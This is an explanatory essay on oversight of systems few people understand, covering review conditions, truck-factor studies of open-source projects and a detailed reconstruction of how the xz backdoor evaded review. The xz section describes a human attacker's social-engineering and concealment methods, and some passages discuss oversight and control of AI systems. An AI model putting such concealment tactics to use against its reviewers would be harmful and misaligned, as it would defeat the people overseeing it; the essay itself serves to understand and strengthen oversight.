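# Oversight capacity when very few people can understand a critical system

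## What does it take to oversee a system that few people understand?

Libxml2 is a free software library that reads XML, a common text format for structured data, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all build it into their products. In mid-2025 one unpaid volunteer, Nick Wellnhofer, maintained it. He wanted to train new maintainers but could find no candidates, as Brockmeier reported in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy* (2025). He stepped down later that year, and volunteers were maintaining the library again by December, according to *Re: libxml2 video about its abandonment*, a message on a PostgreSQL mailing list.

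Millions of people depend on many systems that few people understand. Banks and public agencies run programs whose authors retired long ago. Aviation regulators certify aircraft that only the manufacturer's engineers know in detail, and AI companies sell models whose inner workings they cannot fully explain. Someone has to check these systems, but few people know enough to do it.

### Oversight, capacity and understanding

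Oversight means checking what a system does, with the power to stop or change it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition, the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. The first definition is broader and leaves open whether software can do part of the job.

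Oversight capacity is the amount of competent review that reviewers can complete in the time available. Suppose a project has two qualified reviewers who can each spare ten hours a week, and reviewing one change properly takes five hours. Together they can review four changes a week. If developers submit twelve, the other eight wait or are merged without review. Adding five helpers who cannot follow the code does not increase the number of changes that can be properly reviewed.

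Whether oversight capacity is sufficient depends on what needs checking. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses this relation for AI as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what deployed systems can do that has serious consequences, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, constrain and interrupt those systems. The two terms have no common scale, as the paper stresses, so the formula is shorthand and can't be used to calculate a number. The paper also observes that a constant gap can still be unsafe if review was inadequate to begin with. This applies to older technology too.

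Understanding a system means being able to predict what it will do when conditions change and to explain why a fault occurs, which takes more than knowing how to operate it. How much understanding is enough depends on who needs it and for what (Zhu, Lu and Ding, *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, 2026). A materials scientist and a community representative can both understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities while knowing different things about it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a correct answer, or the feeling that an explanation was clear, is poor evidence of understanding.

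### Five conditions for a real review

A reviewer must understand the system, have access to it and to evidence about it, have time to review it, be independent of the people whose work they review, and have the authority to stop or change the system.

In a hypothetical case, a city's water utility uses a program to set the dose of chlorine, and its rules require an engineer, Dana, to approve every new version. When all five conditions are met, she reads the changes, works out that the new version would add too much chlorine when the river is cold, and blocks it. Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes.

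- Without access, Dana gets a slide deck and the vendor's own test results, which do not include a cold river.
- Without understanding, she has every line of the code and cannot tell which lines matter when the temperature drops. She checks that the forms are complete.
- Without time, she receives thirty thousand changed lines on Thursday for a launch on Friday, and samples a few.
- Without independence, she is reviewing a formula that she designed herself, and she reads it with the same mistaken assumption she had when she wrote it. A bonus tied to the launch date would do similar damage.
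- Without authority, she finds the fault and reports it, and the version goes live anyway because her opinion is only advisory.

In all five cases the utility's files show that a qualified engineer carried out a review.

Sterz and colleagues arrive at much the same requirements by asking when a person can reliably avert a risk. The person must have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know enough about the situation to choose that action (epistemic access), be able to decide on it and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). Authority corresponds to causal power, and they warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where nobody takes the reviewer's objections into account. Access and understanding both fall under epistemic access, but they are worth separating because a court order can provide documents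 without providing anyone able to understand them.

In their account, a person under time pressure who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not be able to learn enough to act on it, and an override that is open for a split second gives them almost no chance to intervene. Scheduling enough hours for oversight is not sufficient either, because when a system works well for long stretches, people sensibly turn their attention elsewhere, and this habit eventually becomes what psychologists call learned carelessness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds principles from research on work design, including that reviewers should find the job meaningful.

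Independence is the condition that people most easily mistake for a matter of organisation charts. Conflicts of role are one part of it: Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and police the fairness of the software that ranks them. The other part is statistical. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts an older model from research on software reliability. Let b be the probability that the builder makes a mistake in a given situation, and t the probability that the reviewer misses it. The chance that a mistake gets past both is then

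P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t),

where E[b] and E[t] are averages over all the situations the system meets, and the covariance is positive when builder and reviewer tend to fail in the same places.

In a made-up example, half of all changes are routine and half are hard. The developer makes no mistakes in routine changes and errs in 20 per cent of hard ones. The reviewer would miss 10 per cent of mistakes in routine changes and 50 per cent in hard ones. Multiplying the average rates, 10 per cent and 30 per cent, suggests that 3 per cent of changes will contain a mistake that the reviewer misses. The true figure is 5 per cent, because the developer makes mistakes only in hard changes, where the reviewer misses half of them. Ghanem cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently by different people to the same specification. The programs failed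 on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In review, it means that several reviewers miss the same fault for the same reason, so adding reviewers helps little.

Other recent work describes review when the conditions are missing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally in the loop but cannot in practice judge independently. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for language model applications, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone actively questions the evidence and reasoning. Substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or when the output reads fluently enough. These lists agree closely, but that is weaker support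 than it looks because they are conceptual and draw on overlapping literature. According to *LAAF*, most independent evaluation of oversight mechanisms has taken place under simulated conditions.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concluded that the vast majority of research showed people unable to oversee algorithms reliably. He argued that policies that rely on such oversight create a false sense of security and let vendors and policymakers escape blame. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed. In some studies, human operators caught the errors of automated systems. For certain tasks, people were also more accurate when they picked from a short list of options that software had built to contain the right answer with a set probability. Most of this research concerns people judging the outputs of decision software, such as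 risk scores for defendants, so it applies only loosely to an expert reviewing code or an aircraft design. Still, it makes it hard to assume that a reviewer is effective just because the post exists.

Oversight can also be unfair to the reviewer. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control is not morally responsible for the outcome. Institutions can blame that person anyway, and Zhu and colleagues cite work on the "moral crumple zone", in which someone is held responsible despite never having had enough control.

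### Withheld, scarce and missing knowledge

A reviewer may fail to understand a system because others are keeping the knowledge to themselves, because very few people have it, or because nobody does. These cases can look the same from outside.

Withheld knowledge exists, but its holders do not share it. Libxml2 is a small example. In a comment under Brockmeier's article, a reader reported finding 448 kilobytes of differences between Apple's published copy of the library and the version it was based on. Many of the changes were apparently related to security, and most were unexplained. Someone at Apple presumably knows what each change is for, but Apple's list of modifications consisted of links to an internal bug tracker that outsiders cannot read. The remedy is disclosure, whether by law, contract or agreement.

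Scarce knowledge is knowledge that few people have, whether or not they are willing to share it. Wellnhofer's code was public and he offered to mentor newcomers, so further disclosure could not have helped. Addressing scarcity requires training, pay, time for handing over, and some way of protecting the few experts from work that others could do. Researchers gauge how concentrated knowledge is with the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose departure would leave most of a project's files without anyone who knows them.

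Knowledge is missing when nobody has it. The developers of a large AI model can inspect every number inside it and still not know why it gave a particular answer. A subpoena or training course can't supply an explanation that nobody has yet. The remaining options are to do research and, until it succeeds, to limit where and how people use the system.

Misjudging why few people understand a system wastes effort and can hide the problem. When a company declines to explain a system, a reviewer without access cannot tell whether the company is keeping a secret or has no explanation to give. The reason can also change over time, because knowledge that only a few people have goes missing when the last of them leaves.

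### Tacit knowledge

Writing everything down protects against that day less well than one might expect, because much expertise is tacit, meaning that people use it but have not written it down and often cannot. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example.

The classic argument that programming depends on such knowledge is Peter Naur's. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a group, A, that had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a machine. A second group, B, tried to extend it for a slightly larger language. Group B had the full annotated code, lengthy design documents and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed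 at length in its documentation. These additions would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions had made it ineffective.

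Naur concluded that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, with the code and documentation secondary. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the outside world and why it is written as it is, and can see how best to modify the program to meet a new demand. Seeing how to modify it depends on recognising similarities between situations, which Naur thought no set of rules could capture, just as none can capture the likeness between two faces. New programmers acquire the theory by working alongside people who have it.

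Some unwritten knowledge is more ordinary. Below Wellnhofer's resignation notice, *Stepping down as libxml2 maintainer*, the new maintainer of a sister library asked him how to manage the input and output buffers after recent changes. The new maintainer had been studying both codebases and found functions that looked relevant, but could not tell from the surrounding code how to use them. A page of documentation might have answered the question, but nobody had written one, and the quickest source was still Wellnhofer, who was leaving.

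### Must someone understand the whole?

People who think about these systems disagree on whether safe oversight requires anyone to understand the whole of one.

Naur's argument is the best case for saying that overseeing a system requires understanding it. Programmers can usually make a given modification in many ways that all produce the correct behaviour. Some fit the program's design and others don't, and only a person who holds the program's "theory", Naur's term for the understanding its programmers build up, can see the difference. Tests of behaviour would therefore pass while the program decayed. Once the team that holds the theory has dissolved, Naur calls the program dead, even if it still runs and produces useful results. This becomes apparent when someone needs a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

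The other view is that no large system is completely understood, and that there are good substitutes for complete understanding. Engineers divide a system into modules with fixed connections, so that a person who knows one part can rely on the others without studying them. They test the parts and the whole. They also limit what the system may do. In the water utility, a valve that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose of chlorine prevents an overdose whatever the software does, and the person who fits it needs to understand chlorine and pipes but not the code. Sienicki and Sienicki apply this view to AI, arguing that reviewers need not follow every internal computation if automated checks, bounded permissions and independent authorisation keep the system's activity within limits that people can assess. Zhu and colleagues add that a group can understand a system collectively even if no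 member understands all of it. Some would also give part of the oversight work to AI reviewers or to proof checkers, which are small programs that mechanically confirm each step of a formally written proof.

Both positions have weaknesses. Naur relied on a handful of cases he had experienced or heard about first-hand, and conceded that there were no controlled studies of programming methods. He called it strictly impossible to rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, but allowed that revival may be possible with a lot of work in practice, where some knowledge usually survives. Wellnhofer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever maintain the sister library again, but new maintainers soon took it over. Whether they have the theory in Naur's sense will become clear only when they have to change something deep in the design.

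The substitutes also depend on understanding, though indirectly. The valve works because someone knew that too much chlorine was dangerous, but it doesn't protect against too little, which could let disease through. Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to test, and modules help only while faults stay inside their boundaries. Ghanem would leave many checks to machines, but would keep people accountable and give them authority over what the system ought to do and the power to halt it as a last resort. For a group to understand a system collectively, its members must be able to find and combine one another's expertise and renew it as people come and go, which a project with a single maintainer cannot do.

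Much of the dispute therefore depends on how often a system changes and how well people know the ways it can do harm. Overseers can rely mostly on limits and tests if the system rarely changes, its dangers are familiar, and someone can shut it down in time. A system that its makers rebuild every few months and that keeps surprising them needs people who can predict what it will do next.

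## How concentrated is the understanding of widely used software?

Researchers estimate how many people understand a program from the changes made to its code, because they can't count those people directly. Most projects keep their code in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every change (a "commit") with its author and date. The truck factor is one such estimate.

Programmers worried about software depending on one person long before they had a formula for measuring that dependence. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, who had just come from a meeting where the main objection to using the programming language Python was that it depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum, posted a made-up news item announcing his death to the Python mailing list. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016)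 retells the episode and sets out a method that several later studies adopted.

### From a change history to a number

The method starts from the latest version of the code. It leaves out documentation, images and other projects' code, merges names and email addresses that seem to belong to the same person, and traces the history of each remaining file. Everyone who has changed a file then gets a score for it, called the degree of authorship:

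DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. Because of the logarithm, other people's first few changes lower the score more than later ones. The weights come from earlier experiments on other software.

A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75 per cent of the highest score anyone has for that file. "Author" means someone who should be able to maintain the file from now on, regardless of who first wrote it. Avelino and colleagues chose these thresholds by examining 120 files from six well-known projects. In 64 per cent of cases, the author identified by the formula was also the person who had last changed the most lines.

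Suppose A created a file and has changed it five times since, B has changed it ten times, and C has made one small fix. A scores 4.41, B 4.31 and C 2.57, so A and B count as authors and C does not.

The second half of the method assumes that a project is in serious trouble once fewer than half of its files still have an author. The algorithm repeatedly removes the person who is an author of the most files, until the share of files that still have an author drops below half. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

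In a hypothetical project of six files, developer A alone knows files 1 to 3, A and B both know file 4, B alone knows file 5, and C alone knows file 6.

| Step | People left | Files that still have an author | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100% |
| Remove A | B, C | 4, 5, 6 | 50% |
| Remove B | C | 6 | 17% |

The algorithm stops only when less than half remains, so it continues after A, which leaves exactly half, and stops after B, giving a truck factor of 2. Such details can matter a good deal in small projects. *A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors*, by Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, describes the same algorithm with a rule that stops at exactly half, which would give a truck factor of 1.

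Removing the biggest author each time is a shortcut that may miss a smaller group whose departure would do the same damage. Checking every possible group takes too long. A project with 230 contributors, for example, has more than 113 million groups of four. Ferreira and colleagues ran an older algorithm that checks every group, and after three days it had finished for only one of 35 projects.

The method's bigger weakness is that it treats all files alike. Suppose file 6 checks passwords and the other five draw menus. The project's security then depends on C, yet the algorithm identifies A and B as the key people. If C leaves, five of the six files still have an author, so the loss is minor by the algorithm's standard.

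Thousands of people have contributed to Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, most of them by adding a short installation recipe for some program. Avelino and colleagues found that Homebrew's truck factor was 250 with these recipes included, but only 2 without them. They removed the recipes by hand, as they did with the driver code in Linux, but they note that the line between core and other files is less clear in many systems, at least to non-experts. This means that someone has to understand a system fairly well to measure how many others understand it.

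### Do developers agree with the scores?

Avelino and colleagues calculated truck factors for 133 popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, after excluding those with the fewest developers, commits and files. Even so, 45 (34 per cent) had a truck factor of 1 and 42 (31 per cent) had a truck factor of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57. PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, had a truck factor of 18.

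A truck factor of 1 is a warning sign for oversight because more than half of the files would have no author left without the main author. When that person changes one of these files, the commit history shows no other obvious independent reviewer. Someone else may know the file from reading it, but the truck factor doesn't measure that.

The researchers then asked the developers about these results and got usable answers from 62 projects. Developers from 31 projects agreed that the algorithm had identified the main developers, those from 18 agreed in part, and those from 9 disagreed. When asked whether the project would be in trouble if these people left, developers from 24 projects said yes, 6 said partly and 27 said no. The rest of the answers were unclear. The method is therefore better at identifying the main developers than at predicting what would happen if they left.

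Most of those who said no argued that somebody else would step in. Three projects had already lost their only main author by the time of the survey. Homebrew-cask, an extension of Homebrew, was fine, which a developer credited to thorough documentation and people willing to teach newcomers. In the Metrics library, some problems went unresolved for a long time until another developer offered to take over. PocketHub, an Android app that GitHub had built and then dropped, was almost inactive.

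Ferreira and colleagues later compared three truck factor algorithms with developers' own answers for 35 projects. The Avelino algorithm matched the developers' number in 71 per cent of them. An algorithm that divides credit for a file by each person's share of the commits matched in 69 per cent, and one that tests random groups of departing developers matched in 34 per cent. The Avelino algorithm matched for all 20 projects that developers said depended on one person, but for only 4 of the 13 where they gave a number between two and five.

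That perfect score for one-person projects deserves some suspicion. For 27 of the 35 projects, the reference answers came from the earlier survey, in which developers saw the algorithm's result before they replied. They accepted the algorithm's figure as the reference answer in 20 of those cases and corrected it in the other seven. Developers of the remaining eight projects answered without seeing a result first. The researchers deny that showing the result biases the test, because the projects' leading developers confirmed or corrected every figure. But people who see a plausible number first may well agree with it. The researchers also discarded another 40 replies because they could not extract a number and names from them.

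### What happens when all the main authors leave?

Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, examined the history of 1,932 popular GitHub projects year by year to find those that had lost every developer in the truck factor group. They counted developers as gone if their last commit was at least a year older than the project's newest one. By this test, 315 projects (16 per cent) had lost all their main authors at least once. Of these, 128 (41 per cent) survived, meaning that at least one new person became a main author.

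In 86 per cent of the surviving projects, a single developer took over. Since 66 per cent of the losses had occurred in projects with a truck factor of 1, this often left a project as exposed as before. Nearly two thirds of the surviving projects recovered within a year of the loss, and the chances of recovery fell quickly after that.

The researchers also surveyed 33 of the people who had taken over. About half said they did it because they used the software themselves. The barrier they mentioned most often was lack of time. Five said they had trouble getting permission to change the official copy of the code, in some cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared.

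A few of the "losses" counted under the one-year rule were probably long absences, since about 18 per cent of the main developers had at some point come back after a break of more than a year. The sample also leaves out projects openly labelled as unmaintained, which may inflate the survival rate.

Less popular projects fare much worse. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study on 36,464 GitHub projects, with a minimum of only 20 stars (users' bookmarks) and ten contributors. About 89 per cent had lost their whole core team at least once, usually within the first three years, and 27 per cent of those survived. As in the earlier study, a single person nearly always rescued each surviving project.

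The jump from 16 to 89 per cent is too large to attribute to popularity without further checks, and part of it may come from how each study defined a departure. The 2019 rule, as worded, would miss a sole developer who stops work if nobody else ever commits, because the project's newest commit would still be that developer's own. Nourry and colleagues counted developers as gone after a year without a commit, which would also include those on dead and finished projects. Projects that recovered were younger and had fewer commits than the rest in the 2019 study, but were older and had more commits in the larger sample. In both studies, most projects that lost all their main authors did not find new ones.

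### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent figures use simpler measures, on samples ranging from 23 projects to almost 190 million. In August 2025 the blog Open Source Security published a count based on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects. About 7 million had a single maintainer, and the catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million. Roughly nine in ten projects with a known count therefore had one maintainer.

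Most of these projects matter to very few people, so the blog also looks at popular packages. On npm, the main store of ready-made JavaScript code, about 13,000 packages had more than a million downloads that month, and about half of them had one maintainer. The pattern changed only among the ten packages with more than a billion downloads, of which one had a single maintainer. About 900,000 people maintained npm's 4 million single-person projects, so losing one person can affect more than one piece of software.

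*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and finds that 84 per cent have one developer. It uses a cruder version of the truck factor, the smallest number of people who together made half of a project's commits. It mainly addresses an error that affects every such count, which is that people commit under different names and addresses and can be counted more than once. The paper traces 106.8 million author names to 62.7 million developers. A project that depends on one person can therefore seem to depend on two, and so look safer than it is.

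A more alarming figure circulated in October 2026, when Ferreira (2026) wrote in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*, an article on the technology site Tom's Hardware, that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two maintainers. The figure probably comes from sheets.works' *The people holding up the internet*, which found that one or two people did the regular work in 11 of 23 projects (48 per cent). The sample was software that phones, browsers and servers depend on, and "critical" seems to mean only that.

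Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects Run on 1 or 2* (2026) counts changes made between 7 October 2025 and 7 October 2026, leaves out bots and merges (commits that only combine other people's work), and treats anyone with ten or more changes as a regular contributor. With so few projects, a small difference in the count changes the percentage considerably. If two of the 11 had had three regular contributors instead of one or two, "nearly half" would have been 39 per cent. The figure describes these 23 projects and can't be generalised to all critical software.

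The count is more convincing as a set of cases, because the projects are so widely used. Android phones, iPhones and most servers work out local time from a single text file, the time zone database. Paul Eggert, a lecturer at UCLA, made 218 of the 251 changes to it that year, and Tim Parenti made 28. Eggert had asked the project's mailing list in 2020 to make Parenti his backup. Between 2008 and 2018, Todd Miller made all but one of the 5,409 changes to sudo, the command that gives administrator rights on Macs and Linux servers. The list also includes the compression tool xz. An attacker inserted a backdoor into it in 2024, and it again has one regular contributor.

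The same feature describes a widely used project that lost its only regular developer for most of a year. Denis Pushkarev wrote core-js, which lets new JavaScript code run in old browsers. By his own count, about half of the thousand busiest websites use it. He went to prison in January 2020 after a fatal road accident. Work on core-js almost stopped during the roughly ten months before his release, while its downloads nearly doubled. Its users either did not know that nobody was maintaining it or had no better choice.

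### Authorship and understanding

Most of these measures count commits, and people can commit code without understanding the system it belongs to. The programmers who spoiled the design of Naur's compiler would have counted as its authors under the formula once they had changed it often enough. The truck factor would have looked adequate while understanding of the compiler was lost.

Authors also forget their own code. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that with old enough code, even the person who wrote it needs "essentially fresh eyes". The formula has no term for time, so someone who created a file and never opened it again keeps a score of 4.391 until somebody else changes it. If many different people each make a few changes, the creator stays above the threshold until the thirtieth change.

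Some developers in the survey thought this hardly mattered, because nobody needs the author of a file that never changes. That is reasonable for routine maintenance, but oversight also requires someone who can explain a flaw when it is found, and a flaw can sit in a stable file for years. Others suggested counting only the past year's commits, much as sheets.works does, but that leaves out a founder who still knows the whole design and now makes three changes a year.

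The truck factor leaves out people who review code without writing any, because the formula scores only those who have changed a file. Yet a careful reviewer may know a file better than its author does. The nearest thing to evidence comes from Symfony, a toolkit for building websites. Its developers named 15 people the project could not do without, while two of the three algorithms put the figure at 11 (the third produced no answer). One of the 15 ranked only 22nd by number of commits but was known for drawing the community into long discussions of proposed changes. The truck factor is too low where such people exist and too high where authors have forgotten their code or never really understood it, and there is no way to tell from the number alone which error is larger.

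AI coding tools have made this harder to measure. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) notes that most developers now use such a tool every week, and argues that writing code is therefore no longer a reliable sign of understanding it. When a developer accepts code that a model wrote, the commit carries the developer's name, and truck factor software treats it like any other commit. The paper argues that adjusting the weights in the authorship score cannot fix this. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) instead tries to measure the effect. It replaces the authorship score with a different model of expertise and examines how AI-generated code changes the resulting truck factor.

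The stronger claim is slightly overstated, because some developers study generated code before they accept it, and programmers were pasting in code they did not understand long before language models existed. But developers endorsed the method in 2015 and 2016, when people typed nearly all the code themselves, so their agreement is weak evidence that it works for projects where people don't. If five people each accepted a fifth of a program that none of them had read, its truck factor would be 3, but nobody could explain a fault in it.

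## Why did code review miss the xz backdoor?

XZ Utils, or xz, is a free set of programs for compressing files. In February and March 2024, one of its two maintainers, who could accept changes and publish releases, released two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. The maintainer used the name Jia Tan and had worked on xz for more than two years. Other people reviewed that work throughout, some of them well, but the backdoor still got into several versions of Linux before Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft with no connection to xz, came across it at the end of March.

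### How remote login came to depend on a compression tool

Lasse Collin designed the xz format with some helpers between 2005 and 2008 (*Timeline of the xz open source attack*, 2024). It compresses files to about 70 per cent of the size they would be in the older gzip format. Distributions, the ready-made versions of Linux such as Debian and Fedora, adopted it for their package installers and for the core of the operating system (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz (*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, 2026).

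The attacker targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use xz, but some distributions had modified it so that, once running, it notified systemd, the program that starts and supervises other programs. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) describes how this modification used a systemd library that loaded part of xz. On those systems, whoever controlled xz could tamper with logins. Arch Linux and Gentoo, distributions that leave OpenSSH unmodified, did not have this problem.

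All of this code was public, but people did not understand how the parts combined. The link from OpenSSH to systemd was added by distributors, not by the OpenSSH developers, and the distributors only wanted a start-up message. Each group could review its own part competently and still have no reason to ask who maintained a compression tool two dependencies away.

### A tired maintainer and a helpful newcomer

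Jia Tan sent a first small patch to the xz mailing list in October 2021, followed by more that still look harmless. In November, Jia Tan submitted a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function with a less safe one, and a reviewer accepted it. Lins and colleagues leave open whether this change was related to xz.

Collin was by then maintaining xz mostly alone, unpaid, and falling behind. In April 2022 someone called Jigar Kumar began to complain on the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) goes through the emails that followed. Collin apologised and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a bigger role. Kumar replied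 that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited how much he could do, and that xz was a hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions.

Collin explained that a successor would need the skills, the time and enough long-term interest in this particular software. Nobody in the thread volunteered. At the end of June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

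Kumar and Ens were probably invented. According to the *Timeline*, the security journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data. Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for this kind of attack, which exploits people's trust instead of their machines. Fortune (2024) reported that a state was probably behind the attack, but nobody had publicly identified Jia Tan.

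In 2022, only Collin had both the understanding and the authority to refuse Jia Tan. He was short of time, and the people emailing him used that to pressure him. Other readers of the mailing list could see the exchange and had no obligation to Jia Tan, but they were few and had no say in who maintained xz. Przymus and Durieux report around ten active members in the project's chat channel. It is also hard to say what anyone should have objected to, since impatient users are common in open-source projects and a new contributor with a new email address is not suspicious.

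### What Collin checked

By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the official code directly. In January 2023 Collin published his last release before the attack, and Jia Tan published a release that March.

Collin kept reviewing Jia Tan's changes. After the attack he went back through them one by one and published his notes on the site of Tukaani, the project's home. The notes record many corrections, most of them made before the attack. He had fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests, reversed a change he disliked, and spotted a fault from an earlier change. But he eventually accepted some additions he thought useless because Jia Tan kept insisting on them, and one faulty change went in because his comments arrived slightly too late. He never reviewed the directory that holds the project's GitHub settings.

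Przymus and Durieux examined 1,020 changes to xz, of which only eight turned out to be malicious. They found that Jia Tan had contributed more documentation and translation than program code. Such work needs little knowledge of the program and attracts little scrutiny, but it makes a contributor look dependable. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, announced releases and handled the move to GitHub, so outsiders got more and more of their information about xz from Jia Tan.

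xz did have one outside check: OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests important open-source programs by feeding them unusual input to expose faults. In March 2023 Jia Tan asked to become the service's contact for xz, and Collin approved. In July Jia Tan asked Google to leave one feature of xz out of the tests. Lins and colleagues report that Google's software confirmed the request came from a listed contact who had contributed to the project and labelled it ready to merge, and that someone then quickly approved it. A Google engineer later explained that developers decide which parts of their project the service tests.

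The *Timeline* allows that the request may have had an innocent technical reason. But Google's staff had given up the authority to refuse it, and the automatic check confirmed who made the request without examining what the change would do. The service therefore stopped being independent of xz when an xz maintainer wanted something excluded.

### The two bad releases

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024 and version 5.6.1 on 9 March, with the backdoor in places reviewers seldom look. Some of it was in files that people do not normally read as code. The piece that activated it was only in the release archives, the packaged copies of the code that maintainers prepare for distributors, and not in the public repository, where the project keeps its code and history.

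Jia Tan built and signed those archives, as Collin confirmed under his user name, Larhzu (2024). The signatures were genuine, but a valid signature shows only that the key's holder produced the file, and here the attacker held the key.

The distributions' packagers, who turn each new release into something users can install, were the next people who could have objected. They had both the archive and the repository and could have compared them. One contributor to the Debian mailing list (2024) routinely did this for every package and had assumed that other packagers had tools for it. But a difference between the two is usually harmless. Malka (2025) notes in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that many projects add manuals or ready-made set-up scripts to their archives. A packager who compared them would have had to know xz's build files well enough to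 tell the one malicious difference from the ordinary ones, and would have needed the same knowledge of every other package they maintained.

Warnings still came quickly. Gentoo users saw crashes on the day of the first release, apparently because of an ordinary bug in related code. On 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions at the place where the backdoor began. Jia Tan supplied a plausible fix, and the second release removed the errors.

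The engineers who saw these errors had access, time and considerable skill, but they were not independent, because the person best placed to explain an odd error in xz was its most active maintainer. Any project that only one or two people understand has this weakness. An outsider who notices something wrong has to ask those people about it and can rarely judge the answer.

Meanwhile, apparently by coincidence, a systemd developer had proposed on 29 February that the library stop loading xz, one of several changes to reduce its dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March. Once distributors had adopted it, the route from xz to OpenSSH would have disappeared. The developer could remove this connection, which most users did not need, without knowing anything about the attack or much about xz.

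Jia Tan and some unfamiliar accounts then pressed distributors to take the second version. Debian did so on 27 March. Tan (2024) asked Ubuntu to follow at 12:45 UTC the next day, in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, and recommended the release because it stopped the Valgrind errors. A little over two hours later, according to the time stamp in Debian's log, Debian's security team went back to an older version.

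### Half a second

Freund had written to Debian privately that day, and he published his findings on 29 March. He measured a failed login at 0.299 seconds without the backdoor and 0.807 seconds with it (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

Andres Freund found the backdoor while measuring very small differences in the speed of database software, according to the account he posted the day he disclosed it (andresfreund, 2024, in *A backdoor in xz*). He wanted the computer otherwise idle, but the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time, even on attempts that failed at once because the user name was wrong. He traced this to a section of xz's library that his tools could not match to any named function. He then remembered an odd Valgrind complaint from his automated tests some weeks before. He wrote that the discovery had "required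 a lot of coincidences", which the common version, that he noticed a slow login, leaves out.

Freund pointed out that he was not a security researcher, but he had worked on the PostgreSQL database for about 15 years, much of it on performance. He told the podcast Oxide and Friends that this had given him a good starting point. He knew where a program's running time normally goes, so he could tell that something was wrong with this one even though he did not know xz. He could inspect everything, had no ties to the project, and chose to spend the time. The only condition he lacked was the authority to withdraw a release. The distributors had that authority and acted within a day or so.

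By then the backdoored versions of xz had reached Fedora, Debian, openSUSE, Arch and others, according to CNCF's *Malicious maintainer introduces sophisticated backdoor in xz*. Most of the affected releases were test versions that few servers ran. Przymus and Durieux knew of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

### Did openness work, or was it luck?

Supporters of open-source software have long argued that publishing code makes it safer. They usually state this as Linus's Law, named after the creator of Linux: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". *Increased security through open source* (2008) argues that users can examine the code themselves or hire someone they trust to do it, and that because different users tend to find different faults, many get found and fixed.

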